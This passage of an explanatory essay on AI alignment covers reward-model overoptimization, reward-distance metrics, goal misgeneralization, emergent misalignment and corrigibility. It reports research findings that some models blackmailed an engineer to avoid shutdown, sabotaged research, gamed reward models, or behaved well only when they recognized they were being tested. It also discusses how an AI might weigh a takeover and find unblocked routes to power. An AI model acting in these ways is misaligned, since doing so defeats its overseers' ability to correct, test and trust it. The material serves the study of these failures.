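| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | about 10 | 0.0000002 |

In the last row, the new model is practically identical to the old one, except that one in 100 million of its outputs gets an extremely high score. This raises its average score by 10 without making it more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, the average score can be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

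If errors are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits how much they can add to the score. Suppose the probability of an error of *t* falls like e^(−*t*). Raising that probability to 10/*t* adds about 10 to the expected score, but it also takes about 10 units of KL divergence, however large *t* is.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more optimistic theorem. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. Both conditions on the errors matter. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of true value, but are large for ordinary outputs and absent for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go overwhelmingly to ordinary outputs with large positive errors, so the search never reaches the very good ones.

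To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of outputs, some random and some from a chatbot, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would score unusually high. If a model gave the highest-scoring text in 1 percent of its outputs, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence would be about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence.

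This is reassuring about those two reward models, but a better search might have found worse outputs. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors probably aren't independent of the true value. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain RLHF's success.

Capping the reward prevents this failure but can cause another. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A cap also wouldn't have helped in the thousand-option example, where an overrating of 1.5 was enough to cause a failure.

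### A distance between goals

So far we have compared scores directly, which works only if both goals use the same scale. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to squared error for this reason.

They measure how often the reward model disagrees with the true ranking of two typical answers. By this measure, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is as good as any method at producing answers that beat typical ones, though if *n* is too large, it still picks answers that the reward model overrates. But a small rate of disagreement doesn't guarantee a small loss of value. In the example with a one-in-a-million bad option, the learned goal would misrank at most about two pairs in a million.

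The simplest measure of the distance between two goals is ordinary geometric distance, where we square the differences between their scores, add them up and take the square root. Suppose one goal gives three options scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, and its exact opposite gives them −0.01, 0 and 0.01. The distance between the two goals is only about 0.03, even though they rank the options in reverse order. If we multiply scores of 1, 0 and −1 by 100, the ranking stays the same, but the distance between the old and new scores is about 140.

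The 2*e* bound still holds for the tiny goal and its opposite. An AI that pursued the opposite goal would lose only 0.02, but that is the largest loss possible. A useful distance between goals has to account for how much could be lost and ignore differences that don't affect what an AI would do.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a distance, called EPIC. Until then, researchers had usually judged a learned reward function by training an AI on it and watching the result, which can be misleading. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the AI has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The AI goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

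EPIC compares the reward functions themselves, without training an AI on them:

1. Remove potential shaping. Imagine giving every state a height. At each step, the AI receives *g* times the height of the next state, minus the height of the current one. Over a long run these extras cancel, except for the height of the starting state, which the AI can't change. They have no effect on which behavior is best, so EPIC converts each reward function to a standard form without them.
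2. Choose a wide range of possible steps, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over those steps.
3. Calculate the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 when the rewards differ only in scale, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are opposite.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from pursuing the wrong reward function is at most

16 × *K* × (size of the true rewards) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − *g*)

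where *K* has the same role as *n* in best-of-*n*. It limits how many times more often an AI that optimizes either reward function takes any particular step than that step occurs in the comparison. If the comparison leaves out a step that the AI will take, no *K* is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

Even when the guarantee applies, it can be very weak. If *g* is 0.99 and the size of the rewards is 1, earning 1 at every step gives a total of 100. With these values, even if *K* is 1, the bound is 1,600 times the EPIC distance, so the distance has to be well below 0.06 to be reassuring. For a small world with 32 states and 4 actions, giving all possible steps equal weight in the comparison guarantees only that *K* needn't exceed 4,096. The distance might then have to be below 0.000015.

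### Sound and complete distances

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticize EPIC for comparing the loss with the size of the rewards. They think the loss should be compared with the gap between the best and worst results that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can achieve. A loss of 1 is minor if this gap is 100, but total if the gap is 1. Rewards can be large even when the gap is tiny, so nearly everything at stake can be lost even if the EPIC distance is small.

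They want a distance to have two properties:

- It is **sound** if a small distance guarantees a small loss. More exactly, if the AI switches to any policy that the learned goal ranks at least as high, the loss is at most some constant times the distance, as a share of the gap.
- It is **complete** if a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. There is always some switch that the learned goal would accept and that loses at least another constant times the distance.

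The distances they propose, called STARC metrics, have both properties. They all follow the same recipe:

1. Remove every difference that doesn't affect how the reward function ranks policies, apart from scale. This includes potential shaping, and also differences that average out. For example, an action that pays 2 on heads and nothing on tails is equivalent to one that always pays 1, because the AI can't control the coin.
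2. Rescale each reward function to the same size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

Suppose a single choice has three options, A, B and C, with intended scores of 10, 5 and 0. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking, so we can subtract the average to get 5, 0 and −5. The length of this list as a vector is √50, or about 7.07, and dividing by it gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71.

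Now take Gleave and colleagues' AI, which ranks C above B, and let its learned scores be 10, 0 and 5. The same steps give 0.71, −0.71 and 0. The geometric distance between the two lists is 1, and halving it, so that the largest possible distance is 1, gives 0.5. Here are the results for this AI and three others:

| Learned scores for A, B, C | Plain distance | STARC distance | Largest possible loss |
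|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 110, 100 | 182 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 10, 5, 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 6 percent |
| 10, 0, 5 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 75 percent |
| 0, 5, 10 | 14.1 | 1 | 100 percent |

The plain distance is largest for the one AI that ranks everything correctly. The STARC distance rises along with the largest possible loss.

The 75 percent comes from allowing policies that choose at random. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 7.5 points on average under the intended goal and 5 under the learned one. Option C is also worth 5 under the learned goal, but 0 under the intended one. The AI would therefore accept a switch from the coin toss to C, which loses 7.5 of the 10 points at stake.

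Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so in this setting there is essentially one way to measure how close two goals are. They tested 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric.

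### What these distances can't settle

The guarantee covers the worst case over policies, so a large STARC distance doesn't show that an AI will behave badly. The AI with scores of 10, 0 and 5 has a distance of 0.5, but it picks A whenever it can, which is what people want. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more lenient distances. A pessimist who shows that an AI's goal is far from the intended one still needs to show that the AI will end up in a situation where the difference matters.

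The distance also depends on the environment, so a tiny distance is a guarantee only for the options included in the calculation. Suppose an AI scores options A, B and C correctly, at 10, 5 and 0, so its STARC distance is 0. Then a fourth option appears that is worth 0 to people, and the AI scores it 15. The distance rises to 0.66, although the AI's first three scores haven't changed. The thousand-option example shows the same problem.

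Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, since researchers can calculate the distance for the environment the AI will work in, as long as they can sample from it. That is reasonable for a robot arm, but it doesn't help with a superintelligence whose options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

EPIC partly avoids the problem because it can include steps that are impossible in the training environment. But no distance that ignores the environment can be complete. As Gleave and colleagues point out, if the next state is random whatever the AI does, all policies do equally well, and even the worst goal causes no regret.

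Large environments also make the distance hard to estimate. Skalse and colleagues tried a STARC metric on a simulated robot arm, using a version where the largest possible distance is 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between two opposite ones. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but nobody could have used the 0.90 to certify that a goal was safe.

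The most basic difficulty is that all these calculations need the true reward function, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest instead comparing learned reward functions with each other and trusting the larger clusters, where several methods have reached similar answers. This would help with mistakes peculiar to one method, but not with those all the methods share, such as rewarding flattery because human raters like it.

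Researchers could also try to infer people's true goals from their behavior. Any method for doing this has to assume something about how behavior reflects goals, for example that people usually choose what is best for them. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a STARC metric to study such methods and find that a very mild error in this assumption can lead to a very large error in the inferred goal.

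Even with the right assumption about human behavior, different goals can produce the same behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it is unrealistic to eliminate either this ambiguity or inaccurate assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains. But they cite experiments in which more accurate assumptions reduced the error.

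Human values as a whole may not determine a true score for every possible future. People have never had to judge how good most of the futures a superintelligence could bring about would be, and their answers might depend on how they thought about the question. Where the intended goal gives no definite score, we can't say how far off the learned score is.

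## Experiments that measured the same model in two ways

People may have no definite score for every possible future, but researchers can run experiments in which they choose the true scores themselves. They let one model's scores stand in for what people want and train a second model to predict them. Then they optimize for high scores from the second model and check how the first model's scores change. This lets them measure both how well the learned goal matches the intended goal on ordinary examples and what happens when something optimizes that same learned goal.

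### Optimizing a stand-in for human judgment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran an experiment of this kind at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which scored 100,000 pairs of answers. The answer with the higher score in each pair counted as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

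The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score *R* well:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one, and *R* is 0 for the original model's average answer. Roughly, α reflects how much optimization helps, and β reflects how much the proxy's errors reduce that benefit.

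For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to 0 at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is back to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Here is what the best-of-*n* formula gives if α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values:

| Answers drawn (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
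|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline is slow because each step in *d* takes many more draws than the last. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons helped predict which proxies would withstand optimization. Proxies that were larger or had more training data lost less to overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance on the test pairs, and optimizing against them hardly improved the answers. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on the test pairs would be equally robust, whatever their size. But a proxy's test error, like an average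 error, can't show on its own whether hard optimization will leave the answers better or worse than no optimization.

Random noise can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer with a proxy score 2 points above average will then have a gold score about 1 point above average, and an answer 10 points above on the proxy will be about 5 points above on gold. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore think extremal Goodhart caused most of the fall. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might learn to reward length without limit.

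Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that more capable models will exploit a proxy's errors more, but the comparison covers only two models, both very weak by today's standards. They warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

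The experiment also uses a gold model in place of a person, so it leaves out any difference between what raters reward and what people want. If the gold model and the proxies share some mistakes, optimizing a proxy could make answers worse for people without lowering the gold score.

Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgments and found that the reinforcement learning formula fit well. A simple quadratic in *d* fit about equally well, so the exact formula may not matter much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit formula for how the result depends on the amount of preference data.

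### Reward model accuracy and the models it produces

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy predicts how much a language model improves in training. They again used a strong reward model as the source of true scores. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of answers from a standard dataset and from the language model they were going to train. They also made a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave nearly identical scores to the answers that the language model was likely to give.

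Then they used each of the six reward models to train the same language model. The table gives the correlation between each of several properties of a reward model and how much the true score rose after one pass through the training prompts.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
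| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

Reward variance measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers that the language model is likely to give. It matters because this kind of training makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average. If three likely answers score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, training will barely change how likely each one is, even if the ranking is perfect. The perfectly accurate reward model therefore improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones did.

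The negative correlations don't establish a general rule, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to be accurate but unhelpful. Razin and colleagues say the relationship varies with the reward models being compared. The result also concerns how fast the true score improves, not whether optimization eventually leads to a bad outcome. When they kept training with an imperfect reward model, the true score leveled off sooner than when they trained on the true score itself, and it sometimes fell. In best-of-*n*, where only the ranking matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

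Another finding was that the reward model trained only on the standard dataset correctly judged about 76 percent of the pairs in that dataset, but only 59 percent of the less familiar pairs written by the language model. Reward models like this one worked poorly for training other models and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want. Someone who tested the five ordinary reward models only on the standard dataset would have thought this one was the best.

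Benchmarks for reward models have a similar weakness. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores roughly predicted which weak reward models would train language models badly. But all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality, as long as the reward model suited the language model and the prompts. Even a top score often didn't help when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model it was training.

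Researchers have since looked for better predictors. Some reward models write out reasons before choosing an answer, and *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of their choices only weakly predicted the quality of language models trained with them. A score that also took their reasons into account correlated with that quality at 0.947 on one benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that accuracy treats every misranked pair as equally harmful, although some errors do no damage and a few help training. Versions of accuracy that account for these differences usually predicted results better, but the correlation could still be weak.

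So accuracy helps predict outcomes, but how much depends on whether the tested pairs resemble the answers that come up during training. Researchers could check this here by sampling the language model's answers, but they couldn't check it for options that nobody has thought of yet.

### When the setting changes

The agent that ignored the moved coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the coin was usually at the right end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. A baseline agent got the coin 55.5 percent of the time, and the trained agent did only 3.63 percent better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The trained agent probably picked up many coins because they happened to be on its way. Someone who knew only that it got the coin more than half the time might conclude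 that it partly wanted coins.

When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level later collected them anywhere in the level. This supports the optimists, since a little variety in training corrected the agent's behavior in many places the training never covered. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, and developers won't always know which feature of the training data matters.

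Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of these models' harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But when researchers gave the Claude 4 models tools and put them in fictional ethical dilemmas, the models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

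Kutasov and colleagues now think this behavior came largely from gaps in the safety training, after considering whether another part of the training had encouraged it. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on what it learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. The model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

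Part of the remedy also resembled the one for the coin agent. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to the chats and made the instructions more varied. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved faster on the dilemma tests.

The coin agent consistently headed for the end of the level, so it behaved as if it had a definite wrong goal. Claude's behavior, by contrast, depended on details such as the AI's name. That looks more like a disposition that training hadn't settled for this kind of situation than a hidden goal it had all along.

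### Small changes to the weights

A small change to a model's weights can change its behavior a lot. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including some in favor of AI enslaving humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

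The amount of fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on these examples caused hardly any misalignment, even though the assistant wrote the same kind of code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a tiny change to the weights. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. An adapter keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them, and a rank-1 adapter is the smallest kind. If a layer's weights form a grid with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter has one number for each row and one for each column. The correction to each entry is its row's number multiplied by its column's number. The adapter has 19,000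 adjustable numbers, compared with 14 billion in a medium-sized model.

A rank-1 adapter can push its layer's output along only one direction, whatever the input. If that direction matters in many situations, fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer can affect many others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence of something similar in fine-tuned models. The change in a model's internal activity on the narrow training prompts overlapped substantially with the change on unrelated test questions. The misalignment was broad but uneven, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterward.

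Measuring internal activity might therefore help developers detect changes that they would miss by measuring weights. These experiments don't show that small changes usually do harm, since the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad answers. They also mostly tested how models answer questions, which may not reliably predict how the models would act as agents.

### Training on the test

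Comparing two behavioral tests is especially useful when developers have trained a model to do well on only one of them. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test consisted of fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time on average. They then tried several kinds of extra training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words):

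| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned actions on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model acting well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which users face a dilemma and the model advises them | 3 million | about 1% |

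The dilemmas alone don't show which of the models in the last two rows improved more broadly, because both did equally well on them. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered a broader range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misalignment in the audit, whereas the model trained to give advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior.

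Anthropic saw the same thing in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

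The advice worked partly because of its quality. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent, barely lower than with no extra training.

Other training that didn't resemble the test also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

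OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AIs. The model became less aligned in settings close to those documents, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had also trained on reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that whether such training carries over depends on these details.

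In another experiment, different tests gave consistent results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to fix ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on public safety benchmarks while largely preserving its other abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

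This is good evidence that training aimed at a benchmark can improve more than the benchmark score. But researchers already understood these problems well enough to have several benchmarks for them, so the other tests may have been fairly similar to the ones the agents worked on. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

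Anthropic's Jack Lindsey is more pessimistic overall. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This summarizes experience rather than reporting a measured rate, and "often" is consistent with the successes that Kutasov and Chen describe. But it is a reason not to assume, without checking, that a better score on one test means better behavior elsewhere.

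### The same test with less awareness

Researchers can also get two different results from the same model on the same test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted misaligned 0 percent of the time in Anthropic's misalignment tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognizing tests.

Anthropic's researchers then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with recognizing a test, and subtracted it while the model worked. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that the rate of misaligned behavior rose to 8 percent. The weights and the test stayed the same, so the perfect score had depended at least partly on the pattern they removed.

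The higher figure isn't necessarily the rate in real use. Subtracting the pattern may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested, and the scenarios were still artificial. But the experiment produced evidence that doesn't depend on what the model discloses. Lindsey expects such evidence to matter more as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

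### How the pairs compare

Gao and colleagues came closest to measuring the outcome of strong optimization, but they optimized only over answers to prompts. No experiment has measured what happens when a system more capable than people at nearly everything optimizes its goal over actions in the real world.

| Two measures | Experiment | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy's test error and the gold score after optimization | Gao and colleagues | Partly: better proxies held up longer, but gold scores still fell under enough optimization |
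| A reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produces | Razin and colleagues | Poorly, unless combined with reward variance |
| Reaching the coin in training and after it moved | *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | No, though they did after more varied training |
| Behavior in chats and behavior with tools | Kutasov and colleagues | No, for Claude 4 |
| Size of the weight change and change in behavior | Turner and colleagues | No: a tiny adapter caused broad misalignment |
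| Dilemma tests and separate audits | Kutasov and colleagues | No after training on similar dilemmas, yes after training to give advice |
| Safety benchmarks and separate audits | Chen and colleagues | Yes, for ten well-understood problems |
| The same test with and without the pattern for test awareness | *Balancing rigor and utility* | No: 0 percent misaligned became 8 percent |

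## Systems that follow instructions or accept correction instead of maximizing

The harm from an error in an AI's goal depends on how the AI uses the goal. Suppose an AI has a slightly wrong concept of honesty. If it tries to fill the future with as much honesty as possible, it will look for whatever fits the concept best, which may fit only because of the error. If it just uses the concept to check its own statements, it will occasionally say something misleading, and the error may not last long if people can retrain the AI when they catch this.

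How to measure closeness to alignment differs in each case. For the AI that reshapes the future, the measure is how good the world would be if the AI optimized its goal as hard as possible. For the AI that checks its statements, it is how often the check fails in situations that come up in practice. For the AI that people can retrain, it is mainly whether the AI lets them retrain it. So someone could accept everything pessimists say about maximizing a slightly wrong goal and still think approximate alignment is good enough for other kinds of AI.

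### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith takes roughly this position in his November 2025 essay. He grants value fragility for AIs with goals about the long-term future. He also agrees that current methods can't produce what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI whose values are so exactly right that people could let it run the future without ever correcting it. But he doesn't want anyone to build a sovereign. He points out that even one with perfect values would probably take over the world, because it could do more good in charge.

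He wants AIs that follow instructions without going rogue, which includes resisting shutdown, preventing people from changing the AIs' values, and seizing power. Such an AI needs to reliably reject these options when it has them, and its opinions about the ideal future matter much less.

Carlsmith thinks an AI's tendency to follow instructions should concern actions rather than outcomes. A person who refuses to lie asks whether a statement would be a lie, and may refuse to make it even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. Similarly, the AI would check whether an action follows its instructions. It would shut down if told to, even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards. An AI that tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to refuse.

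To show why this tolerates error, Carlsmith imagines two AIs. One is safe partly because it cares about honesty. The other cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI might still be safe, because the two concepts might also match in every dangerous situation it meets. If they differ in one, the AI might do something odd that has nothing to do with seizing power. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, and we don't usually conclude that they will betray us because of those differences.

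He compares the AI's job to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which is much easier than producing the most cat-like picture possible. He says he has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no similar argument about corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to accept correction, shutdown and changes to its goals. Such an argument would have to show that a slight change in an AI's motives, with no effect on its behavior in training, would probably lead it to seek power catastrophically.

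How dangerous a filter's errors are depends on how the AI chooses among the options that pass. Suppose 1,000 options pass, including a harmful one that passes by mistake. If the AI has no reason to favor the harmful option, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. If the harmful option is the best way to do its task, the AI will pick it every time. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that errors are dangerous when a rule has to restrain another goal the AI is optimizing. He is less worried about an AI that pursues outcomes only because its instructions call for them. If it misunderstands its instructions, it might also pursue those outcomes less effectively, and become useless rather than dangerous.

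### How much restraint is enough

In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI goes rogue depends on four things: how satisfied it is with obeying, how much it wants the power it could gain, how averse it is to the means of gaining it, and how much it dislikes failing. In an invented example, an AI values obeying at 70, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and its aversion to the means reduces the value of any takeover attempt.

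If a takeover is certain to succeed, the aversion must exceed 30 to prevent an attempt. If the chance of success is 80 percent, anything above 10 is enough. Below 70 percent, the AI will obey even without any aversion, because an attempt is worth less on average than the 70 it gets from obeying. If developers give it an aversion of 20 when they meant to give it 40, the error is fatal in the first case and harmless in the other two.

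Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that takeover would be so easy for the AI that even a little ambition would be enough to motivate it. He thinks this is a poor assumption for AIs just capable enough to transform alignment research, since people could still restrict what those AIs can do. If a superintelligence had many easy ways to take over, the aversion would have to be almost the only thing stopping it.

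### Routes that nobody blocked

Carlsmith concedes that restraints like these can fail, and gives most attention to the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If developers train an AI not to lie, it may find a way to gain power without technically lying. If they also forbid copying itself to other computers, it may find a way that involves neither. Suppose each harmful route has a 99 percent chance of being one that the AI's rules exclude, independently of the others:

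| Harmful routes the AI can find | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.996 percent |

The odds are much better than this if harmful routes tend to share some feature that the rules cover, such as deceiving people. But a long list of forbidden actions protects less as an AI becomes more resourceful.

In Kouremetis's tests of current models, explicit prohibitions greatly reduced cheating but didn't end it. In the OpenAI test that GPT-5.6 Sol often failed, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target. Developers can evidently teach a model to stay within limits that they know how to test.

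An AI with perfectly human virtues could run into this problem too. Carlsmith notes that if it had enough ways to take over, the usual argument implies that it would find an honest and lawful one. The objection would therefore apply to any rules that leave some route to power open, even rules with no mistakes in them, provided the AI has a reason to take that route.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that corrigibility originally meant that an AI's planning did not conflict with its restraints in this way. The reader expects training to produce an AI that plans to complete its task, with the rules as a thin outer layer.

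Giving the rules the right weight is also difficult. Suppose an AI values finishing a task at 1 and breaking a rule at -1,000. It will abandon the task whenever the chance of accidentally breaking the rule is above 0.1 percent, which would make it useless for a lot of ordinary work. Yet if it values seizing power at 10,000, it will break the rule to do so. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea because an AI would then abandon tasks over even the smallest risk of breaking a rule. He thinks developers will have to find a balance.

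Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes the opposite approach and strictly ranks an AI's aims. Deferring to people comes first, followed in order by preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth and having little impact on the world. The task comes last, and its reward has a limit, so success at the task can never outweigh the other aims. Nayebi proves that this works in the off-switch game, a simplified model in which an AI decides whether to let a person turn it off. The proof applies to an AI that has exactly these aims, and developers would still have to train one that does.

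Carlsmith also accepts that strange motives are harder to predict. If an AI had a human concept of honesty, we could guess which cases would confuse it, but with schmonesty the mistakes could be anywhere. His argument also gives no extra reassurance about AIs that behave well for strategic reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be in radically unfamiliar situations all the time, just because it is smarter and has more options. Carlsmith finds this plausible but avoidable. He suggests that developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test and train it extensively at its new level before giving it more access. The AI would then not have to deal with new opportunities and a new level of intelligence at the same time. The proposal is sensible, but it requires developers to wait before using their best models.

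### The basin of attraction

An AI that is nearly right might also help people improve it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that developers should aim for a "broad basin of attraction" instead of a narrow target. He uses "corrigible" broadly to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and stay in control.

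Most AIs with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to protect that goal, since a successor with a different one would do less to achieve it. But an AI that cares about what its overseer wants, and is slightly mistaken about what that is, can still work out that the overseer would want the mistake fixed. It therefore has a reason to help fix it, and to build successors that understand the overseer better.

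Here is a simple model with invented numbers. In each round of development, people remove half of an AI's error with its help, and its new capabilities add 1 to the error. The AI cooperates as long as its error is no greater than 10. Above 10, it resists, and people can't correct any of the error. The last column shows an AI that starts with no error but gains 6 in each round.

| Round | Starts at 9 | Starts at 11 | Starts at 0, adds 6 per round |
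|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 15 | 16.5 |

The AI that starts at 9 settles near 2, where each round adds 1 and people remove half, which is also 1. The AI that starts at 11 is only slightly worse at first, but it never improves. The one that starts out perfect also ends up outside the basin, because its errors grow faster than people can correct them.

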